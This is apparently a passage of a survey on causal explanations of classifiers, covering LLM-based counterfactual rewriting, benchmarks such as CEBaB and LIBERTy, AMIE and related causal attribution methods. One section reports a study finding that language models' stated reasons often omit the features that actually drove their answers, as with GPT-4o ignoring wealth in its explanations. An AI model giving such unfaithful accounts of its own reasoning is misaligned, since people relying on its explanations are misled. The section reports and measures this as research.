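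Matching took 0.03 seconds per review, while rewriting with ChatGPT took about 2.5 seconds. Gat and colleagues report that matching is up to 1,000 times faster, but that figure compares matching 100 reviews at once with rewriting 100 reviews one after another. Cost has also become a weaker argument for matching, since a later project paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

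The advantage of matching is that every text it uses is real, but it brings back the problem of hidden confounders. Matches come from the existing records, so if reviews with good service also tend to have some unrecorded feature that affects the prediction, the matches will tend to have it too. The second half of the theorem therefore applies to matching as much as to a plain difference in averages.

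### Edits that change something else

One safeguard is to check the other features after each edit. Gat and colleagues train a small classifier for each feature and discard ChatGPT's edits if a feature that should have stayed the same appears to have changed. Without this filter, their matching method ranked wrong edits above real matches more often. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* also tells the language model why an edit failed and lets it try again up to five times.

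In that method, though, the model under study writes the edits, labels their features and judges whether the edits succeeded. If it fails to detect that an edit has made a text more formal, it will neither avoid the change nor report it. The paper acknowledges this risk and suggests checks by people or by several models, but even a perfect check would cover only the listed features.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found a way to handle some unintended edits that nobody has listed. They study reward models, which score a chatbot's answers and guide its training. They use GPT-4o to edit the text, and it tends to correct typing errors even when told to change only the chosen feature. To see how much this matters, they added typing errors to film reviews that begin with a vowel, then estimated how beginning with a vowel affects the score, where the true effect should be close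 to zero.

One of these reviews, with errors in 30% of its words, scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and corrected the errors along the way, which raised the score to −5.6. The apparent effect of the vowel is

−7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0

Reber and colleagues then have GPT-4o rewrite the new version so that it begins with a vowel again. This second rewrite also scores −5.6, and comparing the two rewrites gives

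−5.6 − (−5.6) = 0

The correction of the typing errors cancels out because both texts have been through it. In general, if Re(x, w) is a rewrite of x that gives the feature the value w, the estimate for a text that has the feature is

f(Re(Re(x, 0), 1)) − f(Re(x, 0))

For a text without the feature, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it. As Reber and colleagues added more typing errors, the estimates from single rewrites moved further from zero, while those from double rewrites stayed close to it.

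Double rewriting gives the right average under two conditions. The unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must add to the feature's effect without altering it. Praise for the food could easily violate the first condition, because removing praise makes a review shorter and putting it back makes it longer. If the classifier responds to length, the estimate then includes the effect of length as well as that of praise. The second condition fails if, for example, praise affects the score more in a carefully written review. Double rewriting then measures the effect of praise on reviews that the rewriting has tidied, which is larger than its effect on the originals.

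The second rewrite can also be used to test whether the edits changed only the feature. If they did, changing the feature and then changing it back should restore the original scores. When Reber and colleagues did this with the sentiment of chatbot answers, the distribution of scores shifted, so the edits had changed something else. The test misses any unintended change that the second rewrite reverses, such as the change in length.

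The correction can change practical conclusions. One company designed a reward model to be less biased towards long answers than an earlier model. The plain difference in scores suggested a large improvement, but double rewriting suggested a smaller one. It also suggested that the new model may penalise complex answers. Nobody knows the true effects for these two models, so the main evidence for the method is still the experiment with typing errors.

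### Inputs unlike real ones

An edit can change exactly the right feature and still produce an input that the classifier would never receive in use. A VAE's blurry images are one example, and a photographed hand with a flat overlay may be another. Training did little to shape the classifier's predictions on such inputs. Marginal SHAP has the same problem with non-smokers who carry lighters.

A simple check is to encode a photograph and decode it with the feature's original value. If the prediction changes, the network is responding to differences the generator introduced. Comparing the edited image with this reconstruction instead of the original photograph would remove much of the problem, for the same reason that double rewriting works. We can also train a separate classifier to tell edited inputs from real ones. If it succeeds easily, the network could be using the same differences.

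Many newer image editors use diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into images by removing it a little at a time. To edit a photograph, one can add some noise and let the model remove it while following an instruction such as "plain wings". The results are usually much sharper than a VAE's. But it takes enough noise to remove the stripes, and too much may also change the bird's pose and the branch it sits on. A sharp image can therefore be a worse counterfactual than a blurred one, and its flaws may be harder to notice because nothing in it looks wrong.

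### Correlations the generator has learned

Generators learn from the same kind of data as classifiers, so if bicycles usually appear with cars in that data, a generator asked for a bicycle may add a car. Goyal and colleagues say they can't rule this out for their VAE, which they expect to reduce confounding but not eliminate it.

For example, suppose a generator has learned that green bars are usually vertical. When it makes bars green, it also turns 10% of the horizontal ones vertical, and when it makes bars red, it turns 10% of the vertical ones horizontal. The network outputs 1 for vertical bars and 0 for horizontal ones, regardless of colour. For bars that were originally horizontal, the average prediction is 0.1 in green and 0 in red. For bars that were originally vertical, it is 1 in green and 0.9 in red. The estimated effect of colour is therefore 0.1, which comes entirely from the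 generator's changes to orientation.

The good results for sampled pairs are little evidence against this danger. In the bars and rooms experiments, the feature was correlated only with the class, which the VAE received as an input, so the VAE could hold fixed the one thing that might have confounded the estimate. In the example of cars and bicycles, the VAE receives no label for the cars, so it cannot hold them fixed in this way. Blonde hair is a more natural case, since it may be correlated with make-up or age, but there the results were compared with those from StarGAN. Both generators learned from similar photographs, so they could agree because they make the same mistake.

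Goyal and colleagues propose two diagnostic tests. The first uses the class label as the feature, which should have a large effect on any reasonably good classifier. For the coloured digits, the effect was 0.152. The maximum is about 0.2, because switching a prediction completely from 3 to 7 changes only two of the ten probabilities, each by 1. The second test adds a meaningless feature to a random half of the images. Its effect should be zero, and the estimate was 0.003.

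They point out that passing these tests doesn't show that an estimate is correct, but failing them suggests that it is badly wrong. The second test is especially easy to pass, because a feature added at random isn't correlated with anything the generator could change by mistake. A harder version would use a feature that is correlated with others but can't affect the prediction. For colour, one could convert both versions of each bar to the same shade of grey before running the network. Any difference between the predictions would then come from something other than colour, such as the generator turning a bar on its side.

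## Testing explanations against known effects

Researchers have mostly judged explanations of real classifiers by whether they look sensible or agree with each other. A stricter test uses pairs of inputs that differ in one feature. The explanation method receives only one input from each pair and has to predict how much the classifier's output differs between the two.

### Scoring a predicted effect

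Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, define the individual causal concept effect of changing a feature Z to the value z′ as

ICaCE = E[f(X) | do(Z = z′), U = u] − f(x)

where x is the actual input and u stands for the circumstances that produced it, such as one diner's evening at a restaurant. The first term is the average prediction for the reviews that diner would have written if, say, the service had been good. Nobody can observe those reviews, so in practice a single edited review x̃ replaces them, and the measured effect is f(x̃) − f(x).

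A classifier usually outputs one probability per class, so the effect is a list of changes, a. The explanation predicts another list, b. Its error is the distance between the two, averaged over many pairs of inputs. Abraham and colleagues use three distances:

cosine = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

L2 = ‖a − b‖

norm difference = | ‖a‖ − ‖b‖ |

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine distance compares only the directions of the two changes, the norm difference compares only their sizes, and L2 depends on both.

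Suppose a review mentions a rude waiter, and a classifier assigns it probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for "bad", "average" and "good". With a friendly waiter, the probabilities become 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The measured effect is the change in probabilities, (−0.5, 0, 0.5). Three explanations would score as follows.

| Predicted change | Cosine | L2 | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.2, 0, 0.2) | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
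| (0, −0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0) | undefined | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The explanation in the middle row predicts the right size of change but takes the probability from the wrong class. Its L2 error is no lower than that of predicting no change.

### CEBaB

CEBaB (Causal Estimation-Based Benchmark) starts with 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Crowdworkers edited them to make one of four aspects (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive, negative or unmentioned, while keeping everything else the same. The originals and edits total 15,089 texts. Five people labelled the aspects of each text, and five rated the text as a whole from one to five stars.

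Abraham and colleagues trained several classifiers to predict the star ratings, including one based on BERT, a language model from 2018. The table shows how many stars the rating rises on average when an aspect changes from negative to positive.

| Aspect | Human ratings | BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

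The order is the same in both columns, but BERT's effects for service and ambiance are more than a third larger than the human ones. A good explanation of BERT should reproduce the right-hand column, even where BERT differs from people.

In 99% of the edits, most labellers agreed that the aspect had the intended value, but this doesn't show that everything else stayed the same. For example, one edit changes "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" to "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" According to the labels, ambiance changes from negative to unmentioned. The rating rises from one star to five, so an explanation that correctly predicted a small effect of ambiance would get a large error. Edits also vary from person to person. For 176 pairs of edits with the same original and the same goal, the resulting ratings mostly differed by no more than one star.

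### Why a simple baseline did so well

CEBaB's baseline is a simple form of matching. To predict the effect of better service, it replaces the review with another real one that has good service and the same labels for the other aspects.

The S-Learner fits a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's output from the four aspect labels, then changes one label and calculates the difference in the predicted output. CausaLM retrains the language model so that one aspect can no longer be recognised from its internal activity, but the aspect most correlated with it still can. It then compares predictions before and after retraining. INLP (Iterative Nullspace Projection) repeatedly removes the information a linear classifier could use to recognise the aspect from the model's internal activity, without changing the model itself.

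ConceptSHAP applies Shapley's formula to aspects instead of parts of the input. Each aspect corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, and the value of a set of aspects depends on what the classifier can predict from those directions alone. ConceptSHAP and TCAV originally produced scores for a whole dataset, so Abraham and colleagues adapted them to give an effect for each review.

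The table shows the errors for BERT, along with what each method receives when it has to explain a review. Lower is better.

| Method | Target value of the aspect | Labels of the other aspects | Cosine | L2 | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute review | Yes | Yes | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | Yes | Yes | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Plain difference in averages | Yes | No | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
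| INLP | No | No | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | No | No | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | No | No | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | No | No | 1.11 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| Random guess | No | No | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that the substitute review is the best method overall. It does make the more elaborate methods look poor, but the S-Learner arguably ties with it. The S-Learner has the lowest L2 error for all four classifiers that predict five star ratings, and if we average the three distances over those classifiers, both methods score 0.62.

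The classifier makes a real prediction for a substitute review, so the predicted change tends to have a realistic size. But the substitute also describes a different meal in different words, which adds noise. The S-Learner averages over many reviews, which removes most of the noise but also makes its predicted changes less varied than the real ones.

The noise can be severe. For an LSTM classifier, an older type of neural network, CausaLM has an L2 error of 0.76, a norm difference of 0.76 and a cosine distance of 1.00. We'd expect these scores from a method that always predicts changes close to zero. The substitute review has an L2 error of 0.86 for the same classifier, so by that measure it did worse than always predicting no change.

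The comparison is also unequal, as Abraham and colleagues point out. Adding praise for the service to a review that doesn't mention it has the opposite effect from adding a complaint, but TCAV and ConceptSHAP get no information about which was added, so they must predict the same effect for both. Their aspect directions also separate reviews that mention an aspect from reviews that don't, which gives little information about whether the mention is favourable. CausaLM and INLP can only remove an aspect, so they aren't suited to predicting the effect of a change from bad service to good. The results show that these methods estimate the effects measured in CEBaB poorly, but not that they fail at the tasks they were designed for. INLP is a partial exception, since it matches the best methods on direction despite having less information.

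### Learning from edited reviews

None of these methods used CEBaB's edited reviews for training. Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, train a second network p to imitate the classifier f on both original and edited reviews. Its loss is a weighted sum of two terms:

CE(f(x), p(x)) and CE(f(x̃), p(x with a marker))

CE is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the two networks give the same probabilities. The marker is an extra symbol that stands for an edit such as "service becomes positive". The proxy thus learns to predict f's output on the edited review from only the original review and the marker. A second version has no marker. It runs the proxy on another review with good service and copies over the part of the internal activity reserved for service.

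When trained on human edits, the proxy had an L2 error of 0.45 for BERT, compared with 0.74 for the best earlier method. When real reviews with the right labels replaced the human edits, the version with markers had an error of 0.63. Giving the S-Learner the human edits as extra data hardly helped (0.73), so the improvement seems to come from training the proxy to predict the effects of edits. However, crowdworkers wrote both the training and test edits under the same instructions, so a proxy could do well partly by learning how these people edit.

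Wu and colleagues also suggest replacing the original classifier with the proxy, which predicts star ratings about as well. For the LSTM, the version without markers had an L2 error of 0.54 when explaining the original and 0.42 when explaining itself. Replacing the classifier is attractive for someone still choosing one, but it doesn't help someone auditing a classifier that is already making decisions, because the proxy's explanation of itself is about a different network.

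### References without human editors

*LIBERTy* replaces human editors with a simulation in which the causes of every text are known. In its three datasets, the classifier predicts workplace violence from interviews with nurses, disease from posts on a medical forum, and the quality of job applicants from their personal statements. Equations determine each text's features, and GPT-4o turns those features into a text of 300 to 350 words on average.

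In the nurse data, for example, the department is

D = 0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise

rounded to a whole number from 0 to 3. Gender is 1 for men and 0 for women, race is a code from 0 to 3, 1 means intensive care and 2 means psychiatry. Suppose a male nurse has race code 0 and noise of 0.8. Then D is 1.7, which rounds to psychiatry. If we change the nurse's gender and keep the noise, D becomes 1.2, which rounds to intensive care. GPT-4o then writes the new interview from the same template and the same background facts, with its randomness switched off. The difference between the classifier's predictions is a total effect, because it includes the change of department.

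*LIBERTy* compares methods on five classifiers. It reports an error score that averages the three distances. It also reports order-faithfulness, which is how often a method correctly predicts which of two changes has the larger effect on a class's probability. Guessing gives an order-faithfulness of about 0.5 if there are no ties.

| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with a network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
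| Matching on predicted features | 0.44 to 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching on general text similarity | 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing a feature from internal activity | 0.65 | 0.46 |

This reverses the result on CEBaB, where Gat and colleagues found that rewriting worked much better than matching. *LIBERTy* attributes the difference to CEBaB's human edits. Language models and people both change as little of a text as possible when editing, so agreement between their edits may reflect this shared habit more than accurate estimates of causal effects.

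This is partly right, but it probably isn't the full explanation. The prompt listed which features might change in response, such as a nurse's department after a change of gender, but Gemini 1.5 Pro, the language model that did the rewriting, had to predict how they would change. Matching on predicted features still did better, even though it makes no allowance for such changes and looks for a text with the same department. GPT-4o wrote both the original texts and the matches, so classifiers trained on its style may also have responded to the change of writer when Gemini edited a text.

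The prompt wasn't the best available either. *LIBERTy* says the prompt worked best when it named the features that may change in response, but its results show a lower error with the instruction to keep all other features fixed (0.54 against 0.57). This difference is too small to change the ranking.

The winning method also had an advantage because it measures similarity with a version of DeBERTa, a language model related to BERT, that was trained on the classifiers' task. Its error was 0.16 when the classifier was also a DeBERTa model trained on that task. For GPT-4o, which had no training on the task, the error was 0.48, not far below rewriting's 0.58. So the result may not hold for a commercial model unlike any the auditor has.

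A method with an error of 0.48 can miss an important effect. When GPT-4o judged job applicants, the three most influential features were work experience, education and race. The best matching method put age in the top three instead of race, and rewriting put socioeconomic background there, so an auditor relying on either method would have left out race.

### Effects and stated reasons

A language model can also explain its own answers in words. *Walk the Talk?* tests whether those words mention the features that affected the answer. GPT-4o edits each feature of a question, either removing it or replacing its value, and the model under study answers each version 50 times. The effect of an edit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of answers,

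Σ_y P(y | edited) × log [ P(y | edited) / P(y | original) ]

which is 0 if the edit changes nothing. The test then correlates the features' effects with how often the model's explanations cite them.

One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks which is generally incompetent. The answer choices include "Undetermined."

| Feature | Effect on GPT-4o's answer | Share of explanations citing it |
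|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0.00 |

GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and cited the ambiguity of the men's actions. When the question no longer mentioned their wealth, it often picked the man who was asking for help, although the men's actions were just as ambiguous. The correlation for these three features is −0.50. *Walk the Talk?* reports −0.34, because its statistical model also uses information from other questions.

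Across 30 questions about social bias, the average correlation was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical questions, the scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, in the same order. The uncertainty is too large to rank the models, since the interval for GPT-4o on the bias questions runs from 0.24 to 0.86. A model can also score high when its explanations leave out something important. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the bake sale question, although wealth had an effect of 0.28 and only 2% of its explanations mentioned wealth.

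These models are now old, but similar work has continued. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) inserts a factor into a prompt and rewards the model for mentioning that factor if and only if it changed the decision. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asks models for edits that would change their own decisions. Larger models more often produced edits that did. Prompting the models with rationales made the edits smaller and more like human ones, but also less faithful, so even a convincing explanation needs to be checked by running the model on the edited input.

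*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit explanations of this kind, partly because asking a model to explain itself can change how well it answers. This is a good reason to measure the effects under the same prompt that produces the explanations, as *Walk the Talk?* does.

### Hidden confounders and images

CEBaB and *LIBERTy* score predicted changes, but FCI only produces a graph. Both also label every feature they study, so they don't test the situation FCI is meant for, in which an important feature is missing from the table. *LIBERTy* could be used to test this by deleting the race column from the nurse data, running FCI on the other features and the classifier's predictions, and comparing the arrows with the measured effects.

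Tests on images are less advanced. The datasets of coloured bars and of objects in rooms have known effects, but researchers created the correlations in them. The photographs of moles with and without ink show real skin and pen marks, but only one feature, the ink, changes.

*CBX-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark for images, has multimodal language models rate explanations from 1 to 9. The raters receive the image, the true and predicted classes, and the five most active features with their weights. They judge faithfulness by whether the weights look plausible. They don't see how changing a feature affects the prediction, so an explanation could get a high rating by listing sensible features that the classifier doesn't use.

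*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) measures effects in networks that compute named features before their output. In an aircraft control task, it combines feature values from different matched cases, runs the last part of the network on the combined values and calculates how much of an effect passes through each feature. This tests whether the part of the network labelled "climb or dive" performs that function. But the matches come from recorded data, so hidden confounders could bias the reference estimates.

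### Whether people can use the explanations

An accurate explanation may still not help the person who reads it. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tests this by asking people to predict a classifier's output before and after they see explanations. In forward simulation, they predict the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they know the output for one input and predict the output after a change to that input. LIME improved people's predictions in both tasks for tabular data. People gave some of their highest ratings to explanations that combined several methods, but these explanations didn't clearly improve predictions, so user ratings are a poor test of whether an explanation helps.

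Only counterfactual simulation can distinguish causal explanations from correlational ones. Someone who wrongly believes that the network in the coloured-bars example responds to colour can still predict its output for most new bars, but not how repainting a bar would affect that output.

*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) uses forward simulation for images. Participants identified the features in a picture, then used the explanation to guess the model's output. Some worked with 8, 16 or 32 features, and others with ten example images. Unlike CEBaB's scores, this design accounts for the difficulty of recognising features, which matters because a correct effect is useless to someone who can't tell whether the feature is present. But the explanations came from a logistic regression of the model's output on the features, so they described associations rather than causal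 effects.

Studies with people are slow, so *ConSim* (2025) uses language models in place of users. It describes itself as the first, to its authors' knowledge, to test feature-based explanations by whether they help users predict a model's outputs, but the 2022 study had already done this with people. Simulated users make it cheap to compare many explanations. But they may recognise features that people miss and keep track of far more at once, so an explanation that helps a language model could be too long for a doctor or a loan applicant.

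## What the effects say about the model and about the world

Most effects in the earlier sections are effects on a prediction. But many people who read explanations want to know about the outcome itself, for instance what causes a disease, and a correct answer about the prediction can mislead them.

### Ice cream and drownings

Suppose a town predicts each day's risk of a drowning at its beach from ice cream sales. Half of all days are hot. The risk is 10% on hot days and 2% on cool days, and sales are high on 70% of hot days and 30% of cool days. Ice cream itself has no effect on drownings. If temperature isn't in the table, the best possible predictions are

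high sales: 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 2% = 7.6%

low sales: 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%

Changing the sales entry from low to high therefore raises the prediction by 3.2 percentage points. An auditor could correctly report this as a fact about the program. But if a council closed the ice cream stalls because of it, the average risk would still be 6%, and nobody would be saved.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a feature has no effect in the world because the model ignores it. Suppose the table contains temperature and the number of swimmers, and heat causes drownings only by bringing more people into the water. An accurate model can then ignore temperature, although cooler weather would prevent drownings. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) includes this pattern among five small causal graphs that show where SHAP and real effects agree or differ. In the paper's larger simulations, the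 correlation between SHAP scores and real effects was only 0.34 to 0.64. The plain correlation between each feature and the outcome matched the real effects at least as well (0.52 to 0.64).

Sarpong and Commey report that published applied papers make this kind of mistake, for example by treating a higher score as evidence that a feature matters more "for the underlying phenomenon".

### When an effect on the prediction marks a real cause

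Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, ask when an effect on the prediction does reveal a cause of the outcome. Their measure is the average model intervention effect (AMIE). It switches one yes-or-no input on and off in every case and leaves the others alone:

AMIE(Zᵢ) = E[ f(Zᵢ = 1, Z′) − f(Zᵢ = 0, Z′) ]

Here Z′ stands for the other features, which are all inputs of the model, and f is the predicted probability of the outcome Y. The AMIE is thus an average direct effect on the prediction. Cheng and colleagues' first theorem is that it differs from zero if and only if Zᵢ is a direct cause of Y, given four assumptions:

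- The data are faithful to the causal graph, as FCI also assumes.
- The model's predictions exactly match the conditional probabilities P(Y | features).
- None of the features is a consequence of Y.
- There are no unrecorded variables.

Under these assumptions, a feature that isn't a direct cause gives no further information about Y once all the other features are fixed, so a model that matches P(Y | features) doesn't depend on it. For example, if the town adds temperature to its table, ice cream sales will have zero effect on an accurate model's predictions.

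The proof of the converse has a gap. It shows that a direct cause changes the prediction in some cases, but this doesn't imply that the average change is nonzero. Suppose low prices raise the share of satisfied diners from 40% to 60% at noodle bars and lower it from 80% to 60% at grand restaurants. Half the restaurants are noodle bars, and 80% of noodle bars but 20% of grand restaurants have low prices. Price, type of restaurant and satisfaction are all correlated, so the data are faithful. Yet the AMIE of low prices is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0, so a zero AMIE doesn't rule out a direct cause.

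The assumption about consequences matters because an outcome's consequences often predict it better than its causes do. Flaxman and colleagues took marketing data and added a column equal to the outcome plus some noise. A classifier trained on the data relied almost entirely on this column, and SHAP ranked it first.

Cheng and colleagues point out that experts usually know which variables come after the outcome. But in the scheme used earlier for birds and X-rays, *every* feature comes after it, because pneumonia causes the findings on the X-ray. A pneumonia classifier's AMIEs therefore can't show what causes pneumonia, no matter how accurate the classifier is. For images, Cheng and colleagues instead treat the outcome as a label that someone assigns based on the features. A feature's nonzero AMIE then shows that the labellers used that feature, which is useful for checking a classifier but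 not for finding the causes of the disease.

### Unrecorded causes

Cheng and colleagues distinguish three kinds of unrecorded direct cause, U.

| Kind | Graph | Example |
|---|---|---|
| With an activator | Zᵢ → U → Y | Temperature affects the number of swimmers, which nobody counts |
| With a proxy | Zᵢ ← U → Y | Temperature, which nobody records, affects ice cream sales |
| Standalone | U → Y | Currents that have nothing to do with anything in the table |

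Cheng and colleagues prove in their second theorem that activators and proxies have nonzero AMIEs, and they accept both as substitutes for the missing cause. This is reasonable for activators, since cooler weather would prevent drownings, but not for proxies if someone wants to act on the result. Ice cream sales are a proxy for temperature, so they count as a success under the theorem, even though the paper uses them to warn against confusing prediction with cause.

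They also hold that standalone causes make a causal interpretation impossible, which seems too strong. A cause unrelated to every recorded feature acts like random noise in the outcome. It makes real effects harder to detect, but it doesn't create a link between the outcome and a feature that isn't a cause.

A proxy can also make another feature seem to affect the outcome when it doesn't. Suppose the ice cream stalls offer a discount on a random half of days. The discount raises the chance of high sales from 50% to 90% on hot days and from 10% to 50% on cool days. At a given level of sales, a day is therefore more likely to be hot if there was no discount. The best prediction on high-sales days is 8.7% without a discount and 7.1% with one. On low-sales days it is 4.9% and 3.3%. The discount gets an AMIE of −1.5 percentage points, even though it doesn't prevent any deaths.

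An independence test exposes this mistake, because the overall risk is 6% with or without a discount. The test also works when a feature shares a hidden cause with the proxy. For instance, unrecorded festivals might raise sales of both balloons and ice cream.

The test fails when the variable in the middle also affects the outcome. Suppose lifeguards prevent drownings, and the town posts more of them when its budget is larger and when the weather is hot. If nobody records the weather, the budget gets a nonzero AMIE even with the number of lifeguards held fixed. The test doesn't remove the budget, because the budget is correlated with drownings through the lifeguards. Cheng and colleagues found only 2 to 10 paths of this general kind per 100 random graphs, though real systems may not resemble random graphs.

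The test can also discard a real cause, as PC-Select does in the earlier example of two coin flips. The faithfulness assumption rules out such cases.

### How well the theorems hold up in experiments

Cheng and colleagues first simulated data from random graphs with 40 to 80 variables and trained logistic regressions and random forests on samples of 10,000 cases. They measured "consistency" between the true direct causes and the features with nonzero AMIEs. Consistency was mostly above 93% when every variable was recorded and between about 84% and 99% when some were hidden. With standalone causes, it fell to between 69% and 86%.

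These figures support only half of the theorem. The printed formula divides the number of features in either set by the number of true causes, which can never give less than 100%. The intended formula probably counts only features that appear in both sets, which would give the share of true causes found. False positives would not lower that share.

The semi-synthetic tests are more informative. One uses Insurance, a causal network of 26 variables, to predict the cost of damage to a car. The direct causes of that cost are the damage, the car's value and theft. Cheng and colleagues turned every category into its own column, which gave 80 features, and compared the ten highest-ranked columns under three measures. The results for the logistic regression were as follows.

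| Ranking | Columns from direct causes | Direct causes represented |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE | 6 of 10 | Damage, theft |
| Regression coefficient | 4 of 10 | Damage, theft, value |
| Shapley effect | 4 of 10 | Damage, value |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that AMIE comes closest to the truth. It does if we count columns, but only the coefficients identified all three causes.

The random forest was as accurate as the regression, at 98.6%, but gave "severe accident" an AMIE of 0.17. An accident affects the cost only through the damage, so the AMIE should be zero. It is probably nonzero because AMIE, like marginal SHAP, depends on predictions for combinations that hardly ever occur, such as severe accidents without damage. Some of the inputs are impossible, because switching on "severe damage" leaves "no damage" on too.

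In a second network, Water, the models were 82% to 85% accurate. For the logistic regression, three of the top ten columns by AMIE came from direct causes, as did three of the top ten by Shapley effect. Direct causes tend to rank high in these tests, but a nonzero AMIE alone is weak evidence of a direct cause.

Cheng and colleagues also suggest that experts who already know the causes can choose between equally accurate models by checking which one relies on those causes more. This seems a better use of AMIE, because it doesn't require learning about the world from the model.

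### Scoring effects on the outcome

Another approach is to estimate effects on the real outcome from the start. *CAS* (Georgiades and Varnava, 2026) proposes the Causal Attribution Score for this purpose. The user lists actions that someone could take and estimates the expected outcome for each combination of them. Shapley's formula then divides the total effect among the actions.

For example, suppose the risk of a drowning is 10% with no precautions, 4% with lifeguards, 8% with warning signs and 3% with both. Lifeguards lower the risk by 6 points if they come first and by 5 if they come second, so their contribution is −5.5 points. The contribution of the signs is −1.5. If φⱼ is the contribution of action j, its score is

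|φⱼ| / Σₖ |φₖ|

which is 0.79 for lifeguards and 0.21 for signs. The score omits the direction and size of the effect, so Georgiades and Varnava advise keeping the original contributions when choosing an action.

In simulations with three interacting actions, the average error of the scores was 0.107, compared with 0.173 for separate estimates of each action's effect. The advantage disappeared when the actions didn't interact, as it should. The scores still depend on the usual causal assumptions, including that there are no hidden confounders.

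On real data, Georgiades and Varnava use a variant that scores features by how well they explain differences in a treatment's effect. In data on a bonus for unemployed people who found work, having exactly one dependent ranked 13th for predicting the length of unemployment but 2nd for explaining differences in the bonus's effect. This doesn't mean that having a dependent shortens or lengthens unemployment. The ranking may also be partly noise, since the estimated effect for one typical person was −0.07 in the main analysis but averaged −0.15 over five reruns, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The scores always add up to 1, so they would produce a ranking even if the bonus had the same effect on everyone.

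To avoid specifying a causal graph or a list of actions, Flaxman and colleagues trained a neural network, FADO, on simulated tables with known effects. Given a new table, FADO estimates every feature's effect on the outcome. On new simulations of the same kinds, its estimates correlated with the true effects at 0.79 to 0.98. It did much worse on the marketing data with the added column, which is a copy of the outcome. It estimated an effect of 1.03 for the copy and −0.01 for the marketing e-mail, which a randomised trial had tested. When several causal graphs fit a table equally well, FADO's estimates depend on how common each graph was in its training data.

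### Which what-if questions have an answer

Some questions are about both the model and the world. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a smiling person "attractive", and someone asks what it would have predicted if that person hadn't smiled. *From Black-box to Causal-box* (Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim, 2025) studies when observational data (images, their features and the classifier's predictions) determine the answer. A type of classifier is "causally interpretable" for a question if all accounts of the classifier and the world that fit these data give the same answer.

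Classifiers that use pixels never meet this standard. One classifier might respond to the smile and another to something that has always accompanied smiles, and both would make the same prediction for every recorded image. Running them on edited photographs might reveal the difference, but whoever edits the photographs would still have to decide how the rest of the face would look without the smile.

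A concept-based classifier, which predicts from named features instead of pixels, doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose such a classifier predicts "attractive" if a person is smiling or has high cheekbones. In the data, 60% of smiling people and 30% of people who aren't smiling have high cheekbones. If a person has both features, would the classifier still predict "attractive" if they weren't smiling?

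That depends on whether the cheekbones would still look high without the smile. If how a person's cheekbones look with a smile is unrelated to how they look without one, the probability that they would still look high is 30%. If everyone whose cheekbones look high without a smile also has cheekbones that look high with one, it is 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%. The paper gives 20% for the first case, but its own probabilities imply 30%. Both cases fit the data and involve the same classifier, so the uncertainty is only about faces.

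Hwang and colleagues prove that the data determine the answer if and only if the classifier uses only the features that the question changes and features that those don't influence. A classifier that uses smiling and gender meets this condition, because smiling doesn't affect gender. To get the answer, one replaces "smiling" with "not smiling", keeps the gender and runs the classifier again. This requires knowing what smiling influences, but not the rest of the causal graph. For the classifier that uses cheekbones, one can still compute a controlled direct effect by specifying the cheekbones too, such as what it would predict if the person stopped smiling and their cheekbones stayed high.

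The classifier loses accuracy because it has to do without useful features. For any list of questions, there is a unique largest set of features it can use, and adding questions can only shrink this set. Hwang and colleagues tested this tradeoff on images of coloured digits in which the digit affects whether a bar appears. The classifier that used the digit, colour and bar was the most accurate, but the estimates of how its predictions would change with the digit were wrong. Leaving out the bar corrected the estimates but lowered the accuracy.

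A classifier that used only smiling and gender gave celebrities in photographs higher attractiveness scores if they smiled. Hwang and colleagues note that this fits common sense, but it isn't a test against a known answer. With so few features, everyone of the same gender also gets the same score in the imagined case. The method also doesn't help with a classifier already in use, because it requires building a new one.

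### Whether explanation needs a causal model of the world

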